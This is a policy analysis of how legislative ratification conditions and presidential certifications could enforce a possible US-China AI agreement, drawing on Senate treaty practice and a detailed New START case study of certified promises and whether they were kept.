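# Ratification conditions and executive certification as means of enforcing AI treaties

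## What ratification conditions and certifications are, and where AI agreements stand

A ratification condition is a requirement that a legislature attaches to its approval of an international agreement. Often the requirement is a certification, which is a formal statement to the legislature by a named official that some fact holds or that the government intends to do something. The official may have to certify once, before the agreement takes effect, or at intervals for as long as the agreement lasts.

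The United States Senate has the longest documented practice of approving treaties with conditions. It first did so in 1795, when it approved the Jay Treaty with Great Britain on condition that the two governments suspend part of an article on trade with the West Indies. Observers at the time thought this an American oddity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reservations, Understandings, Declarations, and Other Conditions to Treaties* (2022), but legislatures around the world have since adopted the practice. In arms control, senators have used conditions to fix in writing what a President promised while seeking their votes, and to get assurance that the United States would detect cheating by the other side. A treaty limiting artificial intelligence would raise the same two concerns. It is less clear whether conditions could address them, and that depends first on how the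 Senate approves a treaty.

### From signature to entry into force

The executive branch negotiates and signs a treaty. The President then sends it to the Senate with supporting papers, and may propose conditions at the same time. The treaty goes to the Committee on Foreign Relations, which can report it favourably, unfavourably or without a recommendation, or take no action. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* explains that a treaty, unlike an ordinary bill, does not lapse when a Congress ends, but stays with the committee until the Senate disposes of it or agrees to return it to the President.

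The committee also writes the resolution of ratification, the text on which senators finally vote. The resolution gives the Senate's advice and consent, the constitutional term for its approval, and lists any conditions on that approval. It can be a paragraph or many pages. The resolution for the 2002 Moscow Treaty on nuclear weapons was longer than the treaty, as the advocacy group Council for a Livable World noted in *The Basics of Treaty Ratification in the U.S. Senate* (2010).

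Senators may amend a treaty's text on the floor before they turn to the resolution of ratification. But if they do, the President must reopen negotiations and persuade the other parties to accept the change, whereas he can ratify a treaty subject to conditions without renegotiating it. The Senate often skips the treaty text by unanimous consent and goes straight to the resolution.

A simple majority can add a condition to the resolution, but approving the resolution with its conditions takes two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 attend. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, puts the Democrats at 56 seats in the Senate that convenes in January 2027. A party of that size could add conditions on its own if it could end debate (which takes 60 votes if opponents filibuster), but it would need eleven more senators to approve the treaty. Thirty-four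 senators can block a treaty, so a minority too small to pass a condition can still demand one in exchange for its votes.

The President ratifies a treaty after the Senate approves it, and he can decline to do so if, for example, he finds the Senate's conditions unacceptable. If he ratifies the treaty, he is considered to have accepted them, according to the Congressional Research Service. He or a designee signs an instrument of ratification, a sealed document that generally includes the Senate's conditions. The two governments then exchange instruments or, if the treaty has many parties, each party deposits its own with a specified body. The treaty enters into force when its own requirements for doing so are met, commonly on the exchange or after a set number of deposits.

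New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia on long-range nuclear weapons, took ten months to go from signature to entry into force. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2018) dates the signature to 8 April 2010, the Senate's consent (by 71 votes to 26) to 22 December, and the exchange of instruments and entry into force to 5 February 2011. President Obama sent the Senate his certifications on 2 February, three days before the exchange. The Senate has the most leverage over a President between consent and exchange, because he wants the treaty and cannot properly complete it until he has supplied what the Senate's resolution requires.

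### The terms that the Senate can attach

Senators use several labels for what they add to a resolution. International law defines "reservation", but the other labels come from Senate practice. The examples below come from the Congressional Research Service and, for New START, from Harvard law professor Jack Goldsmith's account of the committee's draft in Lawfare, *New START, Missile Defense, Treaty Amendments*.

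| Term | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reservation | Changes what the United States owes under the treaty, without changing the text | The United States kept a right to use incendiary weapons where doing so would reduce civilian casualties |
| Understanding | Sets out how the United States reads a term, and leaves the obligation as it is | "Armed conflict" in a convention on nuclear terrorism does not include riots |
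| Declaration | Records the Senate's opinion on policy, or the treaty's status in domestic law | NATO is important to national security (in approvals of new members) |
| Condition | Obliges the President to do something if he ratifies | The President must consult committee leaders before New START's joint commission takes up proposals for additional measures |
| Certification | Puts a fact or an intention on record with the legislature, usually because a condition demands it | The President must certify that New START does not oblige the United States to give Russia flight data from missile-defence launches |

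Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, if a condition changes the United States' obligations to other governments, they may treat it as a reservation and object, whatever the Senate calls it. (The United States never ratified that convention, but its executive branch treats most of it as binding custom.) Requiring the President to report to the Senate doesn't change those obligations. Certifications are attractive largely because the Senate can demand many of them without the other state having a say.

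Under U.S. law, a Senate condition may not infringe individual rights or take over a power that the Constitution gives exclusively to another branch, and many commentators hold that it must relate to the treaty itself. Within those limits, the Senate can impose far-reaching conditions. Goldsmith called the Senate's terms for New START "extraordinary, and in some respects unprecedented", and was surprised that the White House had accepted them.

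It is less clear how far courts would enforce the Senate's conditions. The Supreme Court has recognised the Senate's authority to attach them, and lower courts have applied the Senate's definition of torture even where it may depart from the prevailing international one. But in those cases judges were deciding what a treaty meant, so the rulings do not establish that a court would order a President to submit an overdue certification.

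### What a certificate can be about

Officials can certify their own government's promises. A President might certify, for example, that he will ask Congress for money to set up an inspectorate for AI data centres. He can do this easily and immediately because he knows his own intentions. But even a sincere intention can lapse within months, and a successor may never have shared it.

A certificate can instead concern the other state's conduct. The *New START US Senate Resolution of Ratification* came close to requiring one. Its first condition required the President to consult the Senate if he determined that Russia was violating the treaty, or acting against its object and purpose, "so as to threaten the national security interests of the United States". The duty depended on the President himself finding both a breach and a threat, so a President who wanted to avoid a dispute with Russia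 could escape it by reaching no conclusion. A yearly certificate of compliance would leave him less room to do this, because senators could see if he failed to provide it.

Certifications can also cover the ability to monitor a treaty, which is easily confused with compliance. In the White House's *Message from the President on the New START Treaty* (2011), Obama certified that American national technical means (satellites and other intelligence tools that a state operates for itself), together with other measures, were sufficient to monitor Russia's activities under the treaty. He did not certify that Russia was complying. A President can truthfully certify that monitoring is good even while the other side is cheating, and might have to withhold that certification despite full compliance.

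Certifications on any of these subjects can be due before or after a treaty takes effect. For the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Senate asked for some certifications before the United States deposited its instrument of ratification and others periodically afterwards, according to the Arms Control Association.

"Enforcement" can also mean either making one's own government follow through, by funding the inspectors, passing the domestic laws and telling the legislature the truth, or making the foreign government do what it agreed to do. A Senate condition works directly only on the Senate's own government. The New START resolution made its conditions binding "upon the President", and no Senate resolution could bind a government in Moscow or Beijing. A condition can put pressure on a foreign state only through what the United States does next. The United States may withhold ratification until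 some requirement is met, or stop performing its own side of the agreement when a President cannot certify that the other side is performing theirs. That pressure works only if the other government wants the agreement to survive and Congress is prepared to act when the President does not certify compliance.

### What there is to enforce on AI in December 2026

The United States and China reached their main understandings on AI in September and November 2026, neither of which produced a treaty. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the White House issued a fact sheet announcing a channel for communicating about serious incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would warrant using the channel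 or what each side would have to tell the other. The Chinese account of the summit was even vaguer. It referred to continuing to exchange views and preventing misuse, and affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control".

An analysis in War on the Rocks (2026) classed these arrangements as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps rivals take to be more transparent to each other, rather than as arms control, because they include no means of verification or enforcement. Such measures can be useful, as with the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, which the United States used during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. They are also easy to drop. In 2023 Russia announced that it would stop sharing the information about its armed forces that the Vienna Document, an earlier European arrangement, called for.

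Progress since September appears slow from the outside. On 11 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the talks, told a dinner in New York that he hoped to set up a channel for risk notifications and to exchange standards for testing large models, as 凤凰网 reported in *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). His phrasing suggests that the channel was still mostly a plan. Taiwan's United Daily News site, 聯合新聞網, reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng would lead the next round on 27 November. News reports up to 4 December do not confirm that it took place.

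Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and reached the understanding that sounds most like a rule. It is known chiefly through Bessent, who described it in a television interview the next day, which The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He said that humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but also that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", which is a much narrower commitment. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff (2026). The Czech site Centrum.cz observed in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* that China's foreign ministry mentioned no particular limits on military systems.

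VOA reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement from the talks included the understanding. Udinmwen (2026) stressed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how it would work in practice. An official asked to certify compliance would therefore not know what to certify. Centrum.cz asked, for example, whether it is enough for a commander to approve an operation as a whole or whether he must confirm each strike. If approving the whole operation is enough, a President could honestly certify compliance while software chose every target.

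Some senators had already asked for something firmer. On 23 September, just before the Washington summit, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, and sixteen colleagues wrote to Trump. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, a release from the committee's Democratic side, describes the letter as a call for a "formal agreement" on the development, testing and use of the most advanced models. The senators wanted the talks to cover "technological verification of any agreed upon terms", so they recognized that a promise would mean little if it could not be verified. In the passages the release quotes, they did not ask for a treaty or a Senate vote. The seventeen signers are half the number needed to block a treaty in a full Senate and about a quarter of the number needed to approve one.

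The President does not appear to have submitted the dialogue, the incident channel or the Shenzhen understanding to the Senate for advice and consent. No news report up to 4 December 2026 describes him doing so, though the Senate's list of treaty documents is the authoritative record. A submission would be surprising, because the September arrangements are voluntary and the November one has no published text. The United States signed the Council of Europe's AI convention in 2024, but its signature is subject to ratification.

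Senator Bernie Sanders is pursuing domestic legislation without waiting for a treaty. He called AI a national emergency in a speech on 2 December and wants a statute that would create a federal AI department and ban superintelligence outright, as TechRadar reported in *Bernie Sanders pushes plan to ward off AI ‘catastrophe for humanity’*. Wiblin expects the new Congress to be far more willing to act on AI, but still writes of a treaty with China as something the United States might one day want. The President decides whether to seek one, and Trump declared at the summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA.

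## Choosing a form of agreement that the legislature must approve

A legislature can attach conditions only to something it votes on. Arthur Rynearson, who drafted treaty conditions for senators, explained that because the Senate may withhold consent for any reason, it may also set terms for giving it. But a President who doesn't ask for consent doesn't have to accept any terms, and American presidents have wide freedom not to ask. Setear argues in *The President's Rational Choice of a Treaty's Preratification Pathway* that neither the Constitution nor Congress nor the courts constrain the President's choice of form. This claim is too strong for arms control, where a statute sometimes requires Congress's approval, but it fits most other diplomacy.

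### Four forms of agreement

An Article II treaty is one the President makes with the Senate's consent, under Article II of the Constitution. A congressional-executive agreement is approved by both houses of Congress through an ordinary statute. Presidents make sole executive agreements on their own constitutional authority, and these bind the United States in international law without a vote in Congress. A political understanding creates no legal obligation. The September and November understandings with China appear to be of this kind.

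| Form | Who votes | Majority | What legislators can condition | How a later President can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | Senate | Two-thirds of senators present | Ratification, and what the President does afterwards | By giving the notice the treaty requires; Congress and the executive dispute whether he may do so alone |
| Congressional-executive agreement | Senate and House | Simple majority in each, though ending debate in the Senate usually takes 60 votes | Anything Congress can enact, including funding and domestic law | The same dispute over notice, but the statute stays in force until Congress repeals it |
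| Sole executive agreement | Nobody | None | Nothing beforehand; Congress can refuse money or legislate later | By his own decision, on the agreement's terms |
| Political understanding | Nobody | None | Nothing, unless Congress passes a law giving itself a review | By ceasing to observe it |

Congress can also approve agreements before negotiations begin. The Congressional Research Service (2023) describes statutes that give the executive advance permission to conclude agreements. Legislators then have to write their conditions into the statute before they know what the other government will accept.

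In 1972, Richard Nixon submitted one arms agreement with the Soviet Union as a treaty and another for approval by statute. *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) records that the Senate approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by 88 votes to 2. Nixon sent the Interim Agreement, a five-year limit on new missile launchers, to both houses, and it passed the Senate by the same margin and the House by 329 to 7. Legislators obtained terms through the statutory route too, when Senator Henry Jackson won an amendment calling for equal limits in any later agreement. The amendment became important during negotiations for the next treaty.

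Sole executive agreements are harder for Congress to influence. The Congressional Research Service's *Congress and the Scope of the President’s Article II Foreign Policy Authorities* notes that the Supreme Court has upheld the President's power to make certain agreements alone, and has at times treated silence from Congress as an invitation to act. A President could probably use this power to agree with China to exchange warnings about AI incidents. If Congress did not object to a series of such agreements, a later President could cite its silence to justify a more ambitious one.

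Requiring Senate consent to a treaty offers limited protection against a President withdrawing from it. In 2020 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on law, concluded that the President alone decides on withdrawal and that Congress may not interfere. Congress took the opposite view in the 2024 defence authorisation act, which bars a President from leaving NATO on his own. The Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* points out that the 2020 opinion binds neither Congress nor the courts. The courts may not settle the matter soon, since in 1979 the Supreme Court declined to decide a challenge by members of Congress to President Carter's termination of the defence treaty with Taiwan.

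Legislators have also tried to prevent withdrawal by restricting spending. *Congressional and Supreme Court Restraints on Treaty Termination* (Taheran, 2023) cites members of Congress who relied on a ban on using federal funds to announce a withdrawal from NATO. Congress could put both devices into a statute approving an AI agreement. A President who accepted the 2020 opinion might still give notice of withdrawal, but any rules the statute imposed on AI companies would remain law until Congress repealed them. Approval by statute therefore gives an AI agreement some domestic protection that a Senate resolution cannot.

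### Whether a cap on AI training already needs a vote

Congress has restricted the President's choice of form for agreements that limit American forces. Under 22 U.S.C. 2573(b) (*Policy formulation*, 2021), officials need a treaty or further legislation from Congress to commit the country to cutting or capping its forces or "armaments" in a militarily significant way.

Suppose the United States and China agreed that nobody in either country would train an AI model with more than a fixed amount of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. The argument for requiring a vote begins with the fact that this cap would also bind the Pentagon. Much of the evidence for this argument comes from opponents of AI treaties. In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) argue that AI is giving the United States military advantages by strengthening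 cyber defence, advancing autonomous systems and making the defence workforce more efficient. If so, a limit on the most capable models also limits what the armed forces can field, even when a private company does the training. The U.S. Code's *Arms Control and Disarmament* chapter also defines arms control broadly, to include verification and inspection as well as limits.

The best argument on the other side is that an armament is a weapon, and a general-purpose model is not one. Armies use steel and computers too, but few people would call a limit on steel production a limit on armaments. Companies train most large models for commercial customers. Negotiators could strengthen this argument by exempting military systems, which would let the armed forces train models without limit. But the exemption might not help the Pentagon much if it buys its best models from companies under the cap,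 and each government would worry about what the other was training in secret.

A President might also argue that the section restricts only what officials do under an Act of Congress, whereas he negotiates under the Constitution. That may be true of signing an agreement, but he would struggle to carry it out under the Constitution alone. He would almost certainly need statutory powers to stop an American company from training a model, and if he relied on a broad reading of an existing statute, he would be acting under an Act of Congress and the section would apply.

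On the better reading of the section, a binding cap that covered the Defense Department's own training would need a treaty or new legislation. The argument for requiring either is much weaker for a civilian cap with a real military exemption. The section does not apply to a voluntary cap, which does not "obligate" the United States to do anything, so a President who wants to avoid Congress has a reason to choose the least binding form. It is also unclear who would sue him, so legislators would probably have to rely on refusing him money or new powers. Even where the section applies, the President can choose a statute over a treaty, so the Senate is not guaranteed a two-thirds vote.

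### Reporting when nobody votes

If the President chooses a form of agreement that needs no vote, Congress can still require the executive to disclose the text. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 originally required the executive to send Congress any binding agreement other than a treaty within sixty days of its taking effect. Amendments passed in 2022 require the Secretary of State to report monthly, provide the texts and explain the legal authority for each agreement. They also extend the duty to non-binding instruments that could reasonably be expected to have a significant effect on American foreign policy.

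The chair or the senior minority member of either chamber's foreign affairs committee can also bring a non-binding instrument under the Act by writing to the Secretary. The senior minority senator on the committee could therefore request the text of the Shenzhen understanding on military AI without waiting for control of the Senate to change. The request might not yield much. If the two presidents only talked, there may be no instrument to provide. The Act also excludes non-binding instruments that the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies conclude or carry out under their own authorities, and that exclusion could easily cover an understanding about the role of humans in military decisions.

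Reporting also comes too late for legislators to attach conditions, because the government has already made its commitment. It mainly gives them a text on which to base hearings, funding restrictions or a new law. Congress could pass a statute giving itself a vote on AI understandings, as it did in 2015 for the Iran nuclear deal.

### Required terms fixed in advance

Congress set terms for civil nuclear export agreements before negotiations began. Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires an agreement with a foreign government before American companies can export reactors or nuclear fuel to that country. The section lists the terms that these "123 agreements" must contain, which Congress tightened in 1978. The partner must promise, among other things, to use American supplies only for peaceful purposes, to accept safeguards on them and to ask before passing them to anyone else.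 In most cases, the United States must also keep the right to demand their return if the partner tests a nuclear device.

The President sends Congress the proposed agreement with an assessment of the proliferation risk and a written finding that it poses no unreasonable risk to American security. If the agreement contains all the required terms, it can take effect after a review period unless Congress passes a resolution against it. The President can veto that resolution, so opponents may need two-thirds of both houses to block the agreement. If the President exempts a partner from one of the terms, both houses must vote to approve the agreement.

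Congress combined this model with certification in the first 123 agreement with China, signed in 1985. It let the agreement go forward but barred exports until the President had certified, among other things, that the arrangements with China were designed to ensure peaceful use. No President did so until Bill Clinton in January 1998. By then China had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had promised Washington not to start new nuclear cooperation with Iran. China had other reasons for joining the treaty, so the missing certification does not explain the whole change. But China wanted to buy the exports that the condition blocked, which gave the United States some leverage.

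Congress could write a similar law for advanced AI chips or for access to the internal parameters of American models. Buyers would have to accept set terms on security, resale and inspection, and the President would certify that each agreement contained them. Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) proposed a related bargain, in which the states that control the chip supply chain would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and coordinate so that outsiders could not undercut them. Sam Altman has suggested an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, an idea that McBride and Thierer criticise. Unlike a 123-style law, which would set the terms on which one supplier trades, his proposal would create an international body.

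The 123 agreement is a better model for a deal with a Gulf government that wants American chips than for one with China, which Washington is trying to keep from getting the most advanced ones. It also mainly restricts what the buyer does with American goods, while a training cap would restrict both sides equally. A drafter could still borrow the statutory list of required terms and the President's written assessment. The default needs more care, because if an AI agreement takes effect unless Congress objects, a President can supply a thin assessment and rely on his veto. The certificate would carry more weight if the agreement failed unless Congress approved it.

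### What presidents pay for Senate approval

Kreps and colleagues tried to work out why some presidents have to pay heavily for the Senate's consent while others get it almost free. They begin with a simple model of what politicians want:

utility = (1 − m) + g × m / (m + f)

Here *m* is the share of national resources the politician's state spends on its military, and *f* is the share the rival spends. The first term is what remains for consumption. The second is *g*, the value the politician places on some international prize, multiplied by the state's share of that prize, which grows with its relative military effort. A hawk has a high *g*. A politician whose *g* is low enough would like to cut military spending even if the rival cheats.

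A dovish President knows more than senators do about whether the rival will comply, but he might sign the treaty either way, so senators learn little from his assurances. They look instead for a colleague who knows the subject and is hawkish enough to oppose an unsafe deal. That colleague can ask for something in return for his endorsement, usually more defence spending in areas the treaty doesn't cover. Kreps and colleagues call this concession the "ratification premium". The endorsement remains informative even when everyone knows that the President made a concession to get it, because the hawk would have demanded more to support a treaty he knew to be unsafe.

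The study compares two pairs of treaties, each with one Republican and one Democratic President. In 1972 Nixon agreed to pay for a new submarine and bomber, but Henry Kissinger later said that the administration had been "determined to do" these things anyway. Jimmy Carter had a harder time with SALT II, the 1979 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. Carter had requested a 3 percent increase in the defence budget, but Senator Sam Nunn wanted real increases of at least 4 to 5 percent. Carter announced about 4 percent on 12 December 1979, but the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan later that month, which ended the treaty's chances of approval.

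The Senate approved George W. Bush's Moscow Treaty of 2002 without a vote against it. New START required similar cuts, yet Barack Obama promised $80 billion to modernise the nuclear arsenal when he submitted the treaty. He raised the figure to about $85 billion over ten years as the vote approached. Senator Jon Kyl, the Republican the White House had tried hardest to win over, withdrew his support anyway. Another Republican, Bob Corker, endorsed the treaty with the same funding package on offer.

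With only four cases, the study cannot separate the effect of the President's reputation from everything else that changed between treaties. Russia's 2008 invasion of Georgia, for example, gave senators a new reason for doubt before New START. Obama also accepted that the arsenal needed some modernisation, so not all of the $85 billion was offered to win votes. The study measures what presidents conceded to win approval and does not test whether the Senate's terms made anyone comply.

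The Moscow Treaty had no inspection system of its own and relied on the one in an earlier treaty. When Senator John Kerry proposed amendments to strengthen verification and compliance, the Senate rejected them 50 to 45. Senators who trusted a hawkish President asked for less proof. If President Trump negotiated an AI treaty with China, the Senate might approve it easily because of his reputation, but it might also accept weaker checks than it would demand of a Democrat.

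The spending that presidents usually promise to win votes for a treaty could also cause trouble. Moscow does not seem to have objected when Carter and Obama promised more defence spending outside the treaty limits. An American President trying to win votes for a training cap might promise money for military AI or government data centres. Beijing would have more reason to object, since the chips bought with that money could also train a model above the cap.

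The difficulty of getting a treaty approved may reassure the other government. *The President and International Commitments* (Martin 2003) argues that a President who chooses the slow Article II process when he could have used an executive agreement is signalling that he means to comply. Martin's model predicts that presidents will use treaties for agreements with high benefits. This signal would be useful for an AI treaty, though it would not show whether the President's successor means to comply.

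Senators would almost certainly add terms to an AI treaty. David Auerswald and Forrest Maltzman (2003) examined the reservations that the Senate attached to treaties in the decades after the Second World War. They found that reservations were more likely when a treaty touched security or sovereignty, and when the senators whose votes decided the two-thirds majority were further from the President politically. An AI treaty would touch both security and sovereignty, and the incoming Senate will probably have a majority opposed to the President.

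In *Conditions in U.S. Treaty Practice*, Buys (2016) studied 380 multilateral treaties that the United States had joined and found that conditions, especially those other than reservations, had become much more common over recent decades. She excluded bilateral treaties because the other party must usually accept any conditions before there is a valid agreement. Her finding is therefore better evidence about a future global convention on AI than about a treaty with China alone.

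### Whether two-thirds is out of reach

All this assumes that a President would risk a Senate vote, and past treaties give him reasons not to. Hathaway (2008) noted that the Law of the Sea Convention had been waiting in the Senate since 1994 because a small group of opponents could deny it a two-thirds majority. In 2012 the Senate voted 61 to 38 for a convention on the rights of disabled people, short of the two-thirds it needed. Kreps and colleagues expect polarisation to make ratification politically harder still, especially for Democrats, and to push them towards executive agreements. On this view, senators who insist on a treaty with strict conditions may end up with an understanding that has none.

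Supporters of the statutory route reply that Congress can impose conditions without the votes of 67 senators. Hathaway pointed out that trade agreements with Peru, Colombia and Panama were moving through Congress as congressional-executive agreements while the Law of the Sea Convention waited. A Democratic majority of 56 senators would need four more votes to end debate on a statute, but eleven more to approve a treaty. The statute would also need a majority in the House and either the President's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Some senators would resent giving up the treaty power on a matter this important. But section 2573(b) allows limits on the armed forces to be set by legislation as an alternative to a treaty, so those senators would struggle to argue that an AI cap must go to the Senate alone.

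Approving an AI agreement by statute would also let Congress put the training cap, the funding for inspectors and the certification requirements into one bill. A Senate resolution cannot appropriate money, and a training cap would need domestic law to bind companies, so a President who chose a treaty would have to win two-thirds of the Senate and then seek legislation from both houses. However, a later Congress could weaken the statute's requirements with simple majorities and a willing President, and could do so in a spending bill that few people read.

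## Timing the conditions and checking whether certified promises were kept

Whether Congress approves an AI agreement as a treaty or by statute, it has to decide when the President must meet each condition. New START is the best case for judging that choice. The Senate attached fourteen conditions with different due dates, and the treaty has since expired, so most of the promises can be compared with what happened.

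### When each New START condition fell due

The Congressional Record's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010) prints the resolution as the Senate adopted it. Ten of its conditions matter most for timing.

| When due | Condition | What the President had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Before entry into force | 5 | Certify that the treaty does not oblige the United States to give Russia flight data from missile-defence launches |
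| Before entry into force | 11 | Certify that he intends to modernise or replace the bombers, land-based missiles and submarines that carry nuclear weapons |
| Before entry into force | 12 | Certify that the United States will seek talks with Russia, within a year, on tactical (shorter-range) nuclear weapons |
| Before entry into force | 13 | Certify that he intends to speed up the design of two nuclear weapons plants and request full funding for them |
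| Before entry into force | 14 | Certify that it is American policy to keep developing and deploying missile defences |
| Before entry into force, then yearly | 2 | Certify that the United States can monitor Russian compliance and would get timely warning of a breakout, a rapid move beyond the treaty's limits |
| Yearly, by 31 January | 10 | Certify that Russia is complying, or discuss its violations in detail |
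| If an event occurs | 1 | Consult the Senate, seek a high-level meeting with Russia and report, if he determines that a Russian violation threatens national security |
| If an event occurs | 4 | Inform two Senate committees at once, if he determines that Russia intends to break out |
| If an event occurs | 9(B) | Report within 60 days, if Congress provides less money for nuclear weapons than his ten-year plan requires |

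Senators added the last four conditions on the floor. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *New START Treaty Resolution of Advice and Consent to Ratification* stops at condition 10. On nuclear spending, the committee had only declared that the United States was committed to the ten-year plan and required a report if funding fell short. Senator Carl Levin praised the committee in the Congressional Record for not making the treaty's entry into force depend on a level of funding. The floor amendments went further by requiring the President to certify his spending intentions before the treaty could take effect, but they still didn't require the funding itself to be in place first.

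Of the six certifications due before New START entered into force, four described plans or policies, one described what the treaty text meant, and one gave a judgment about American intelligence. None required the President to have done anything, so Obama could supply all six in a single message. He did so on 2 February 2011, the day he signed the instrument of ratification, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Obama Signs (and Ratifies) New START* (2011).

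The conditions that depend on an event differ in who decides whether the event has occurred. Under conditions 1 and 4, the President decides. Condition 9(B) depends on the sum in an appropriations act, which anyone can look up. When Congress underfunded the plan in the treaty's first year, the administration had no choice but to report.

### What the Senate could withhold

The Senate's strongest leverage over Obama lasted only until the two governments exchanged instruments of ratification. Russia's parliament approved the treaty on 25 and 26 January, according to the Congressional Research Service, so by February little except Obama's own certifications was delaying the exchange.

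After the exchange, the treaty would stay in force unless somebody acted to end it. The resolution attached no penalty to a missed certification or to a report that Russia was cheating. Senators unhappy with what they received had to assemble a majority to cut funds, or refuse the President something else he wanted.

Putting every important condition before entry into force, as this seems to recommend, would have delayed New START. The Senate consented only 45 days before the treaty took effect, and no one could have built a plutonium plant in that time. American inspectors had been shut out of Russian nuclear bases since the previous treaty expired in December 2009, and a delay would have kept them out longer. Levin quoted the Director of National Intelligence saying of the new treaty, "the sooner, the better". With an AI treaty that included inspections, every month senators spent waiting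 for a condition to be met would likewise be a month without inspectors.

Condition 7 shows one way to keep some leverage after a treaty takes effect. It barred the President from agreeing to give Russia flight data on tests of certain long-range conventional weapons until he had certified, among other things, that sharing the data served American security. A resolution on an AI treaty could require the same kind of certification before the President agreed to share technical information about American chips or models. This would work only if the treaty let the President choose whether to share, because otherwise the United States would violate the treaty whenever he failed to certify.

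### The promise to build two weapons plants

Condition 13 produced the clearest dispute over a certified promise. The dispute concerned the Chemistry and Metallurgy Research Replacement (CMRR), a plutonium laboratory planned for Los Alamos, New Mexico, and the Uranium Processing Facility at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Senator Jon Kyl told colleagues that some buildings at the existing plants dated from 1942, and that people at Oak Ridge had estimated that keeping ageing facilities running cost about $200 million a year.

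Kyl's proposal became weaker as he bargained over it with John Kerry, who was managing the treaty on the floor. *Amendment No. 4892, as Modified* (2010), printed in the Congressional Record, would have required the President to certify that he intended to "accelerate" design and to request "advanced funding". The adopted version had him certify that he intended to accelerate design "to the extent possible" and to request full funding, over several years "as appropriate", once the design was complete. Kyl accepted that the condition covered only the President's intentions and was "not a requirement that he has achieved a particular result".

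Kerry objected even to this, because the treaty would have to wait for another certificate. He also pointed out that Congress could make a President ask for money but could not guarantee he would get it. Senator John Thune described the amendment as including an understanding that failure to fund the plan would be grounds for leaving the treaty. The resolution the Senate adopted contains no such understanding.

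Obama kept the promise in his first budget after the certification, requesting $7.6 billion for nuclear weapons work in fiscal year 2012, the full amount in the ten-year plan. Congress cut $416 million from the request. It gave the plutonium laboratory $200 million, $100 million less than he had requested, according to the Arms Control Association.

A year later, the administration's budget for 2013 contained no construction money for the laboratory and delayed the work by at least five years, as the Arms Control Association's *GOP Raps Obama on Nuclear Budget* reported. Total spending on nuclear weapons work would still rise by 5 percent, but would be about $300 million less than the plan had projected. On 16 February 2012, Kyl read Obama's certification aloud in the Senate and said that the new budget "breaks that commitment to the Senate" (Congressional Record, 2012). The Heritage Foundation's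 *Bait and Switch on Nuclear Modernization Must Stop* likewise argued that the administration had broken its promises within the treaty's first year.

The administration replied that circumstances had changed. In August 2011 Congress had passed the Budget Control Act, which forced cuts across the government. Thomas D'Agostino ran the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for warheads. He said existing laboratories could do the plutonium work and that using them would save $1.3 billion over five years. He called the decision a deferral rather than a cancellation.

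Obama's certificate was probably true when he signed it. He asked for the money within days, which is good evidence that he meant to build the laboratory. He also had a defence on the wording, because he had promised full funding only after the design was finished, and it never was. A five-year delay is much harder to reconcile with his promise to accelerate design. Rising costs are a poor excuse, since Kyl had told the Senate during the debate that each plant would cost about $5 billion or more. The Budget Control Act is a better excuse, though it also means Congress helped make the promise harder to keep.

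The $416 million cut triggered condition 9(B). The President's report, due at the end of February 2012, arrived on 5 June and ran to a page and a half. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Panetta and Chu* (2012), the administration reported that it wanted no money beyond its existing request, that the shortfall had done no harm so far, and that staying in the treaty remained in the national interest. The condition forced the executive to answer the Senate's questions, but it set no standard for the answers and no penalty for lateness.

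House Republicans tried to supply the missing penalty. Representative Michael Turner and seven colleagues introduced a bill to deny money for cutting deployed warheads until Obama certified that he was funding modernisation as planned. In May 2012 the House passed a defence bill with similar language, which the White House threatened to veto, while the Senate Armed Services Committee left the link out of its version. The Arms Control Association's *Rep. Turner Undercut by Appropriators on CMRR* reports that neither chamber's appropriations committee restored money for the laboratory. The United States met the treaty's limits by the February 2018 deadline.

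Obama may have lost more in goodwill. Bob Corker had voted for New START partly because of the modernisation plan, but in June 2012 he told a hearing that he would be "very reticent to agree to any treaty with this administration" (Collina, *Key Senator May Oppose New Treaties*). Obama never brought another nuclear arms treaty to a vote, though Russia's lack of interest in one is probably the larger reason. A threat like Corker's matters only to a President who expects to need the Senate again, so a President who planned to submit no more treaties after an AI treaty could ignore it.

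The government formally cancelled the plutonium laboratory in August 2014. According to *DOE Project Management* (2016), a study by GAO, the audit office of Congress, the government had spent more than $450 million on the project before deferring it. Officials planned instead to put new equipment in existing buildings for between $1.5 billion and $2 billion. GAO found that this would probably provide less capacity for analysing plutonium than the cancelled building.

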